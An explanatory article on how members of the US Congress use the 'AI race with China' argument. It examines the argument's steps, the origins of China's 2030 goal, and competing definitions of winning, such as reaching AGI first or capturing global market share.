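# The AI race with China as an argument in the US Congress

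## The race argument and how it works in Congress

Members of the United States Congress often present policy on artificial intelligence (AI) as a race with China. The argument is usually that China intends to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that Congress must therefore pass, or drop, some measure. Politicians of both parties, company executives and expert witnesses use it to support very different policies. Some want fewer rules for AI companies, while others want more research money or tighter limits on selling chips abroad.

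On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, about the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened by saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. If advanced chips were reaching China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded that smuggling happens. Huang did not dispute that there is a race. "America must win the global AI competition," he wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), adding that there are "earnest policy debates" about how. The statement's first principle was that the world's AI infrastructure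 should run on American technology, which is a reason to sell widely. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, attacked Nvidia's sales to China, as Scott did, but also wanted to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" at home.

### The four steps

Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. **Aim:** China means to lead the world in AI by 2030.
2. **Ability:** China could succeed.
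3. **Stakes:** Chinese leadership would do the United States grave harm.
4. **Remedy:** the proposed policy makes that outcome less likely.

Speakers often leave out one or two of the argument's four parts. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican who chairs a House subcommittee on economic growth, included all four on April 16, 2026, in remarks that the House Oversight Committee published as *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026). He cited China's 2017 national AI plan as evidence of its aim, which is to become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. As evidence of ability, he said that Chinese models, often released as open-source software, were spreading into telecommunications, finance and the governments of developing countries. This is evidence of adoption, but it doesn't settle whether the models are as good as American ones. He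 described the stakes by saying that whichever country dominates will largely write the rules for everyone else "for generations to come". His remedy was less regulation, because he said red tape does "not make AI safer" and only slows American companies down. The policy depends on that last claim, but Burlison gave no figure or example to support it.

Each of the four steps can be true or false regardless of the others. China could want to lead but fail, or it could succeed and cause no damage beyond lost export sales. The first three steps could also hold while the proposed policy does nothing or makes things worse. Someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance and treats them as statistically independent should give the whole chain about a 24 percent chance. In practice the steps aren't fully independent, because a government that firmly wants to lead will spend more on it, which raises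 its chances. A cheap policy against a very grave harm can still be worth having at those odds, but strong evidence of China's ambition can't substitute for evidence about the policy.

Speakers differ most in the remedy they propose. On the same day as Burlison's roundtable, the House Select Committee on China held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", and the two members who opened it agreed on almost everything except the remedy. The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar (2026), said in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* that Chinese chipmakers were at least seven years behind the leading edge and that Chinese AI companies kept up by buying what they legally could and stealing the rest. On this account, China's ability depends on American technology, so the remedy is legislation to cut off the supply.

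André Carson, speaking for the Democrats in *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement*, also said the stakes "could not be higher" and backed enforcement against smuggling and theft. But he argued that the Trump administration was throwing away the American lead by cutting university grants and putting a $100,000 fee on visas that AI researchers often use, when 38 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States come from China. He said the Defense Department's contract dispute with the maker of Claude, an American AI model, also helped Beijing. Accepting what both speeches say about the danger does not settle whether chip laws, visas or grants would do more to address it.

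### From a speech to a law

A congressional hearing puts claims on the record but doesn't change the law. The committee's majority largely controls which claims are heard, because it picks the topic and most of the witnesses. A typical example is the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), held on December 1. It consisted of a charter (a background memo), opening statements from two Republican chairmen, and testimony from four witnesses: two company founders, the head of the organisation A11yVets, and the mathematician Terence Tao.

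The minority party can usually invite a witness too. The U.S. House record of an earlier AI hearing lists two witnesses from technology trade associations alongside Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow labeled "Minority Witness".

Many witnesses stand to gain from the remedy they recommend. In May 2025 executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD told the Senate Commerce Committee how the United States could stay ahead of China. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, was already looking to cut regulation, and the industry was lobbying the administration with the same argument, according to Dawn's *AI giants give Congress policy wishlist for beating China* (2025). The executives may still be right, but their stake in the remedy is a reason to ask someone else for evidence that it would work.

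Advisory commissions work more slowly. Congress creates them by statute, appoints their members and receives their reports. Lawmakers can then quote the findings and turn the recommendations into bills. The standing commission on China, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), reports every year and holds its own hearings. A 2025 hearing on a Chinese industrial plan was titled *Made in China 2025—Who Is Winning?*, which presupposes a contest.

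Congressional committees amend bills and vote on whether to advance them at sessions called markups. In January 2026, the House Science Committee held a hearing on the White House's AI plan. Its chairman, Brian Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at AI Hearing* that he looked forward to advancing AI legislation within weeks and hoped the hearing would inform it. Months later, the committee took up ten bills at a markup, including an AI Security and Innovation Act. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin recalled the January hearing and its discussion of the Chinese Communist Party's heavy investment in AI.

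Most bills that leave a committee never become law, so their sponsors look for a larger bill that is sure to pass. They usually choose the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy and authorises military spending each year. Babin told the January hearing that the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which organises civilian AI research across federal agencies, became law in January 2021 as part of the defence act for fiscal year 2021. An AI measure is probably easier to add to a defence bill if its sponsor can describe it as part of a contest with China.

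### What "race" can mean

To frame an issue is to present it so that some of its features stand out and others go unnoticed. Some scholars find such definitions too loose to be useful. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) responds with four criteria from the communication researchers Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson: a frame must have recognisable concepts and wording, be common in journalism, be easy to tell from other frames, and be visible to people other than the researcher who proposes it. Race framing, which presents AI policy as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win, meets these criteria fairly easily. Its vocabulary of leading, falling behind and winning is easy to recognise.

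What the two countries are racing towards is much less clear. People use the word for at least four different things.

In a *military arms race*, rivals build up their military capability in reaction to each other. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was describing this kind of race when he ordered the use of AI in a variety of military systems and said that "speed wins" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026).

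A *race to AGI* is a contest to be the first to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. At a June 2025 hearing, the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi warned of China's "all-out push to dominate AGI", and the Republican Zach Nunn called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation", according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

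In a *commercial contest*, companies compete for customers. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of who is ahead, since the leading companies work for profit and don't build weapons. It also warns that, with so many statistics on AI, a careful selection can support any story.

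An *innovation race* is a contest between states over research and new technology, which they value for prosperity, security and status all at once.

A country can lead in one of these senses and trail in another. It could sell the most AI services in Africa while trailing badly in the most capable models, or field good military drones without leading in either. Only the race to AGI has anything like a finish line, and people disagree about whether reaching it first would give a lasting lead. Speakers often treat these meanings as one. At another Senate Banking hearing, in June 2026, the Republican Jim Banks said that the leading nation would both dictate how the global economy runs and "command the high ground in military power", as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. Evidence that China is gaining market share would be relevant to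 his economic claim but much less so to his military one.

### Whether it is an arms race

Scholars have argued most about the military label. The best-known case against it is *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021). Scharre argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon, and that most of its long-run benefit to a country will come from civilian use. The paper applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as simultaneous, abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rival states, driven by the rivalry itself. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation; in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 25. The United States and China arguably meet Wallace's other conditions, roughly comparable power and closely entangled defence policies, but they do not meet the one on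 spending. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget.

The arithmetic supports Scharre on total spending, because even doubling a 0.7 percent share would add less than one percentage point to the budget's growth. But a rapid build-up could still be happening within that small share, and the figure covers only one country in one year, well before Hegseth's order. Scharre also notes that other definitions of an arms race set different thresholds or none. He still sees risk in the competition, but prefers the term "security dilemma", for a situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind.

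Later work mostly agrees about AI as a whole. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It reports that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition in general, because the technology has so many uses, but accept that the competition could include an arms race in military applications. The review covers one specialised literature and cites only a few works on this point, so it doesn't establish what the wider field thinks. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025), a forum in the journal *Geopolitics*, uses "arms races" for several overlapping competitions that AI intensifies, in nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare, rather than describing a single AI arms race.

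*Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (Schmid, Lambach and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle position. It finds that governments treat innovation as contributing to national security and pursue status alongside economic aims, but that most opportunities for cooperation across borders go unused. A German-language follow-up, *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025), argues that the arms race metaphor misrepresents how AI development works and proposes "geopolitical innovation race" instead.

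Law professors Arbel and Tokson object to the "race" framing in any form. The White House's AI plan compares the contest to the space race, which ended with the Moon landing, but they see no such endpoint for AI. They still think an American lead is worth having, much as it would be in any other globally competitive industry.

Little of this has reached Congress. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee titled a hearing "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party".

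### How common the framing is

The largest count, of newspaper articles, is in *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), which compared four ways of writing about AI: as a competition between powers, as killer robots, as an economic gold rush and as a world without work. According to its executive summary, the competition frame appeared more often than the other three in a search of more than seven million articles in the LexisNexis database from 2012 to 2020. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which started in 2019 mainly on a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on AI risk.

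An earlier CSET study, *Mainframes* (2020), examined the purposes for which people used the competition frame in articles from the news agency Reuters and the trade publication Defense One. In the United States, those who most often used it to motivate action came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. Neither study measured how often members of Congress raise China in their own proceedings.

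Chamber of Progress' *New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (2023) describes a study that used an AI topic model, software that sorts text by subject, to analyse testimony from 28 congressional hearings on AI in 2023. Republicans were "far more likely" to bring up China and American competitiveness, while Democrats more often raised discrimination, misinformation and labour. The announcement gives no percentages, so "far more likely" is hard to judge. Chamber of Progress, which produced the study itself, is a technology-industry coalition with corporate partners, though it says they have no vote on its positions.

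The partisan gap in that count may well have narrowed since. The evidence for 2026 is reporting, chiefly *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* in the Capitol Hill newspaper Roll Call. Republican Andy Barr used the race to argue for more coal power, and his fellow Republican Brett Guthrie declared an "AI arms race with China" while his committee considered a bill to waive environmental rules for mineral refineries. Democrat Gregory Meeks cited an "overwhelming consensus that America must lead the AI race" in arguing against the administration's decision to allow some chip exports. Fellow Democrat Frank Pallone (2026), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, also used the race against the administration that June, contrasting China's advances in research with the administration's record. Voters seem less concerned about the race. In a spring 2025 RAND survey that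 Roll Call cites, 37 percent of respondents rated American leadership in AI as "critical".

Some people close to the process have tired of the race argument. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, told a House Ways and Means subcommittee in January 2026 that talk of winning the AI race had become "commonplace", and added, "we just keep saying it and what strategies do we have?" Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney who now works on AI legislation at the Law Reform Institute, called the framing "incomplete". He accepts that the competition is real, but told Roll Call that the narrative is "used to unlock" other policies, including overriding state AI laws, faster construction and export controls, and that each needs to be judged on its own merits.

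## Where the 2030 date comes from

The 2030 date comes from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council, the country's cabinet, completed on July 8, 2017 and published on July 20. Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania, who study Chinese technology policy, published an English translation within two weeks, now available as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council wrote of leading the world. Later American accounts describe China as overtaking, displacing or dominating, which are stronger claims.

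### Three stages to 2030

The plan sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. For each year, it has one target for the technology and two for the size of the industry, in renminbi (RMB), China's currency. One size target is for the "core" AI industry and the other is for the related industries that AI should help to grow.

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced level worldwide | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB |
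| 2025 | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB |

To go from one target to the next, the core industry would have to grow quickly, by about 22 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 and about 20 percent a year after that. The targets measure the size of China's industry and not its rank, so meeting or missing them would be weak evidence of who leads. China could pass a trillion RMB and still come second if the American industry grew faster. The passage that sets the targets also doesn't define "core industry", so a statistician who counts more kinds of company will find them met sooner.

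The claim about leadership rests on the general goal that Chinese AI should reach world-leading levels by 2030, "making China the world's primary AI innovation center". A bullet point below it adds "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". The 2030 goals mention neither the United States nor AGI.

It is uncertain whether "primary" means the single leading centre. Kania, one of the four translators, elsewhere describes the goal as becoming a "premier innovation center", which could mean one of several. The stronger reading, which most Americans have adopted, is more natural because the same sentence in the plan also calls for world-leading levels. But a country could become the world's main centre for AI innovation without leading in every kind of AI, or in its military use.

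The State Council acknowledged that China still had far to go. It claimed second place in the world for scientific papers and patents in AI, and a lead in speech and image recognition. But it said China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, high-end chips, important products and systems, and the software and materials to support them. It added, "Cutting-edge talent for AI is far from meeting demand." People who present the plan as a threat rarely cite this passage, though it is better evidence of where China stood in 2017 than any of the plan's goals.

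### Neither a forecast nor a budget

The plan sets a target for 2030, but in English it can look like a prediction because the translation often uses "will", as in AI industry competitiveness "will reach the world-leading level" by 2030. Planners write targets this way, just as a company might set a sales goal by telling its staff that revenue will double by 2030.

The last part of the plan explains how officials should carry it out. A high-level group coordinates the work, and a new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology runs it day to day. Government departments have to break the goals into tasks, decide who is responsible for each and write annual plans. Departments and local governments run trials, and successful ones are repeated elsewhere. The State Council expected to adjust the programme as the technology changed. The plan's results therefore depend a good deal on how ministries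 and provinces interpret their part.

The plan's section on resources gives no spending figures. It calls for officials to use existing funds, attract private investors and leave the market the "dominant role" in allocating resources. China later spent heavily on technology, but the plan alone doesn't show how much China would spend on AI or what the money would buy.

The translators also published an analysis of the plan, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), in which they did not entirely agree. Creemers argued that the plan was "not a moonshot", because the Moon landing had a single clear objective, whereas the plan resembled a "Santa's list" of wishes, with little on how to achieve them other than spending money. He thought some passages were there only to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy. He still expected Beijing to put considerable resources into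 the plan, and thought it would be wrong to dismiss it as paperwork. He thought it equally wrong to see it merely as a "ploy for world domination", since its drafters were mostly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country.

Triolo and Webster believed that the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was fading, pushed the plan to stay relevant. They expected private companies to do the most to advance Chinese AI, since the companies had the data and could pay for the best researchers. They also doubted that one country could lead in AI as a whole, since a Chinese company might build the world's best language software for Chinese speakers but have nothing to sell to speakers of other languages.

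Kania takes the plan's ambitions more seriously. She points to its detailed research agenda and its call for civilian and military institutions to share technology, and concludes that China might have the potential to surpass the United States. All the translators accept that China wanted to lead. They disagree about how much a government plan could do to bring that about, which can't be determined from the text of the plan.

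### Progress since 2017

The plan called for some Chinese technologies and applications to be world-leading by 2025. In that year's annual threat assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2025), which coordinates American intelligence agencies, wrote that Chinese companies already led the world in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance technology. But the State Council had claimed a lead in voice and image recognition when it set the goal in 2017. China had arguably met the goal by then, so its success in 2025 is weak evidence that it is on schedule for 2030.

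China has done worse on chips, which are a harder test. The 2025 assessment credited it with progress at 7 nanometres, a fairly advanced manufacturing process, but expected it to struggle to make good chips in large numbers without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the machines that print the finest circuits. A year later, the House Select Committee on China reported that the country's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had yet to produce advanced logic chips, which do the core calculations, at production volume. The State Council's 2017 list of weaknesses is still accurate on this point. American policy is part of the reason. From 2019, the first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government to keep the lithography machines out of China, which would have been hard to foresee when the plan was written.

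Accounts of China's AI talent given to Congress on a single day in April 2026 seem to conflict. The Select Committee wrote in its report that Beijing has "some of the best AI engineering talent in the world". Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the same committee that talent was one of China's weaknesses, in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026). Both could be right, because Mahmood was partly talking about attracting people from abroad, and a country can train excellent engineers even if few foreigners move there.

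### How Americans restated the goal

On March 13, 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. The company wrote that American AI was approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The State Council's goal had been to lead the world by 2030, which OpenAI restated as overtaking the United States. OpenAI also linked the goal to AGI, which was not among the State Council's 2030 goals. That link has some basis, because the research agenda in the State Council's plan includes combined human and machine systems whose learning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but this is one undated item on a long list of research topics.

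*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), quotes OpenAI's line as an example of companies repeating the government's rhetoric about a race. In a submission of the same date, Google described a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle. The race argument can evidently be made without a date, but a date makes it sound more urgent.

Later in March the intelligence agencies published their 2025 assessment. They wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy "designed to displace the United States" and make China the world's "most influential AI power" by 2030. The agencies were highly confident that China had such a strategy, but a hurried reader could easily think they were equally confident it would work. "Designed to displace" also goes further than the plan, because it makes displacing the United States the purpose of the policy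 and not just a result. And a country can become more influential by selling cheap products or shaping technical standards, without being the main source of new ideas.

Some of the press coverage left out the qualification. StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S* reported that Beijing "seeks to displace the U.S. as the top AI power by 2030". It also carried a reply from Liu Pengyu, spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington, who accused the United States of having long "hyped up" the threat from China to preserve its own military dominance. The reply doesn't address the specific claim about AI.

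That October, OpenAI (2025) used the date again, this time to argue that the United States should generate more electricity. It wrote of China's "goal to overtake the US and lead the world on AI by 2030". "Goal" is closer to the original than "determined" was, and the sentence mentions both overtaking and leading.

In March 2026 the agencies themselves dropped "almost certainly". The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) described China as the most capable competitor in AI and wrote that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the agencies increasingly describe AI in strategic as well as technical terms. The change from "most influential AI power" to "global AI leader" fits that description, but the new phrase is vaguer because it could refer to research, sales, military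 use or all of them.

The written assessment gives the claim some context. The sentence before it refers to "the leading position of the U.S. in AI innovation", and the sentence after it lists China's means: a large pool of talent, extensive data, government funding and partnerships abroad. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, left out both sentences when she presented the assessment to the House Intelligence Committee on March 19. *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026) repeats the claim about 2030 in almost the same words, followed by a general warning about the risks of using AI at scale. The cuts are understandable, since she had to cover every major threat to the country in a few minutes. But members who only listened to her heard China's goal and very little about whether China can reach it.

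The strongest version of the 2030 claim dates from April 16, 2026, when the House Select Committee on China held a hearing on the theft and smuggling of American AI technology. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, a trade group for domestic manufacturers, reported that Chairman Moolenaar's main message was "that the CCP seeks full AI domination by 2030". This is the group's paraphrase, and it doesn't match the prepared text Moolenaar released, which gives no date. In that text he called for a "decisive lead in the AI race" and added, "We cannot afford a future where Beijing dominates this technology." *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen 2026), by a columnist who attended the hearing, quotes opening words that match the prepared text. Moolenaar may have mentioned 2030 later in the hearing, but the line is not safe to quote as his.

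The date may have come from a witness. Mahmood opened his written testimony by describing China's "grand ambitions to overtake the United States by 2030", then said that China turned to illegitimate methods because it was weak in capital, talent and chips. The trade group's next sentence, still summarising the chairman, was that China "lacks the capital and talent to win fairly, so it steals". The similarity suggests that the group mixed Mahmood's testimony into its summary of the chairman's speech, and changed "overtake" to "full domination" without meaning to exaggerate.

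Eric Burlison got the wording right at his roundtable the same day by using the plan's own phrase.

### The case for the American reading

There are good reasons to use the word "displace". If the world can have only one primary centre of AI innovation, and the United States is that centre now, China can't take the position without the United States losing it. The State Council also saw AI as a contest between countries. It called AI "a new focus of international competition", and it wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage" and "firmly seize the strategic initiative". According to the text DigiChina published, AI was to raise China's "national defense strength" and support military command, decision-making and equipment. Describing the plan as a programme to improve public services would be at least as inaccurate as calling it a plan for world domination.

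The plan is nine years old, but Beijing has not abandoned its direction. The House Select Committee on China points out that China reaffirmed it in its last two five-year plans, and that in April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for the country to master core AI technologies and build hardware and software that it fully controls. These statements mostly show a wish for independence from foreign suppliers, which a country could achieve and still trail in AI. China's later AI Plus policy emphasizes using AI throughout the economy. In written testimony for the April hearing, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI but wanted to put AI to use (Chan 2026). OpenAI and the Chinese government may therefore have had different goals in mind.

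The intelligence agencies may also know things they can't publish. In the foreword to the 2026 assessment, they offer policymakers more information "in a classified setting". Intercepted orders or secret budgets could show that Beijing's intentions go well beyond the public plan, and members of the intelligence committees may have seen such evidence. Outsiders can't rule this out or give it much weight. The simplest explanation for the agencies' date is that they took it from the plan, which gives the same one.

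### An aim is not a forecast

Taken literally, all of the American versions still describe China's aim, with the words "determined", "designed", "aims" and "seeks". The aim comes to read as an expectation mostly because of the context. "Almost certainly" can seem to apply to China's success, and Congress starts to treat the Chinese planners' target as its own deadline.

A claim about China's aims needs different evidence from a forecast. Quoting China's plans and leaders is enough to show that it aims to lead by 2030, and that claim will still be true at the end of 2029 even if Chinese AI is years behind. A forecast has to give the likelihood or timing of China's success, and it can turn out wrong. The agencies' passages on AI don't give the odds that China will succeed. The agencies say their 2026 assessment deals with threats "primarily during the next year", so it is an unlikely place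 for a prediction about 2030.

The 2017 analysis by Creemers and colleagues included something like a forecast. In it, Triolo and Webster wrote that the momentum of private companies would "doubtless" place Chinese efforts "among the world leaders in several types of AI applications by 2030", with or without a government plan. The intelligence agencies' 2025 list of technologies in which China leads suggests that this came true early. But being among the leaders in several applications is much less than being first overall. Kania raised the possibility that China would surpass the United States, but gave no date or probability.

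The evidence is therefore fairly good for the first step of the race argument, that China aims to lead in AI by 2030, as long as "lead" means roughly what the State Council wrote. It gives very little support to the second step, that China could succeed. Mahmood cited the 2030 goal to Congress as a reason to act, and his next sentence was "But its ambitions outstrip its abilities." He estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, and he feared that China would catch up by stealing.

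## What winning and losing are said to mean

Mahmood's fear that China will catch up by theft matters only if China catching up would seriously harm the United States. Politicians who believe it would often speak in very broad terms. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI. Two days later Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described America as the "superhero" of the contest and China as the "supervillain", as Quaggin reported in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026). Neither man explained in these remarks how a lead in AI would turn into power over other countries.

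People who do explain what winning the race means define it in three ways: reaching AGI before China, having the world run on American technology, and putting AI to military use faster than China.

### Reaching AGI first

Members and witnesses argued for this finish line on June 25, 2025, at *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably become the superpower of the century and "set the rules for the rest of the world". He wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project, which the USCC had already proposed as a model for an AGI programme. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said it might be possible to build "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027.

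The theory is that whoever builds AGI first gains a decisive advantage, a lead so large that nobody else can resist it or catch up. Its best-known statement is "The Free World Must Prevail", a section of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his account, AGI would first take over AI research, so that each generation of AI built a better one. The leader would soon have billions of automated scientists that could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

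Aschenbrenner illustrates what that would mean with the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition, with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal speed. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which matches the lead in the Gulf War. The seven months by which Mahmood thought America was ahead would equal only about six years. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but for three months to equal 20 years, progress would have to run at 80 times the normal speed.

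The tenfold figure has some support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The paper also says that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, which may be an early stage of the feedback loop.

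But faster invention doesn't automatically produce military power. The coalition won in 1991 with equipment it had already built and trained with. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues, including the political scientist James Fearon, point out in discussing economic growth that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. The point applies at least as well to weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that the leader might not need to manufacture much, because superhuman hacking could shut down an opponent's forces directly. Much therefore depends on whether software alone could disable a major military within months, which nobody has shown either way.

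China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome them by using better sensors to find submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and shooting down any remaining missiles. Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods and would be hard even for superintelligence to overcome. The attacker would have to find almost every weapon at the first attempt, since a few surviving weapons could destroy several cities.

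Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is less confident than Aschenbrenner. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he accepts that nuclear deterrence might survive but thinks the stakes are too high to count on it. He also suggests that a country could get around deterrence by using AI surveillance and propaganda to take over others gradually, so that there was never an obvious moment for a nuclear response. He gives no odds for any of this. An unlikely catastrophe can justify cheap precautions, but very expensive or dangerous ones are much harder to justify without some idea of the odds. Beijing can also decide that the stakes are too high to count on its own deterrent. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of losing its nuclear weapons could make a government quicker to fire them in a crisis.

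Theft is probably the most awkward problem for the theory. The leader could keep its advantage despite ordinary copying, because if progress runs ten times faster, a rival who copies everything six months late is still behind by what used to be five years of progress. But Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that security at American labs was so poor that China could steal the trained AGI outright and use it to start its own run to superintelligence. That would close the gap almost at once. By his own account, the advantage lasts only if the labs have security that they lacked in 2024.

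Others doubt that anyone will pull so far ahead. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" and that five major American companies were competing vigorously at the frontier, though he added that the situation could change, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). The competition is fair evidence that nobody had a runaway lead at the time. It can't show that nobody will get one, because the theory predicts such a lead only once AI does most of the research.

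Amodei set out his plan for using a lead, the "entente", in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, and credited the idea to a draft from RAND, a research organisation. As Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes it, a group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian governments could then either become liberal democracies and share in AI's economic benefits, or face a superior AI-equipped military. In his 2026 essay Amodei puts more weight on defence and on containing autocracies.

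In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and says it is against American security interests, regardless of one's ethical or geopolitical views. One difficulty is that the strategy requires the Chinese Communist Party to give up power, which it would presumably do only if it had no choice. The strategy can therefore work only if the theory of decisive advantage is right. If the lead were of ordinary size, the Party could refuse and keep building its own AI.

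Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that there were two races. One was an ordinary contest with China for economic and military advantage. The other, towards superintelligence, was "humanity against time", because people might lose control of what they built. He wanted the United States to win the first race and to hold narrow talks with China about the second if uncontrollable AI seemed close.

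### Having the world run on American technology

For Sacks, winning instead means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", as Transformer quotes him. The stack is the whole set of chips, models and applications. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*, he told an audience in Pittsburgh that America would have won if its companies held, say, 80 percent of the AI market in five years. If the Chinese company Huawei held 80 percent, he said, "we did something very, very wrong."

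In MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*, the 80 percent is a share of the world's compute. If most of the world used cheap Chinese models on Nvidia chips, America would be winning on compute but losing on models. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, also said that "the metric is market share" in an interview for Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), which called calculating that share a major complication.

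The Trump administration built much of its AI Action Plan of July 2025 around this idea of winning. It wrote in the introduction that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", and that economic and military benefits would follow. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reprints the introduction with comments from its researchers in *Noteworthy* (2025). The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), directs the Commerce Department to gather proposals from groups of companies for "full-stack" export packages, which federal finance agencies would help sell to countries that join "America's AI alliance". It also directs American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in the bodies that write technical standards.

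The reasoning is roughly that countries unable to get American AI will buy Chinese AI instead, and that switching is expensive once their ministries, phone networks and companies depend on it. The seller keeps the revenue, shapes the standards and can threaten to cut off supply. At the June 2025 hearing, the Republican Zach Nunn said the Chinese company Zhipu was trying to lock emerging markets into Chinese systems before Western companies arrived.

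Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an essay hostile to the Action Plan, agrees that lock-in is real, since AI becomes embedded in infrastructure and defence and is costly to replace. But it also shows that buyers may resist when they notice. After Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to the American stack, Chinese officials told them not to buy the Nvidia chips on offer, and the country's internet regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. China could do this because it has its own chipmakers. A smaller country such as Kenya would have fewer alternatives, so the lock-in argument is stronger there.

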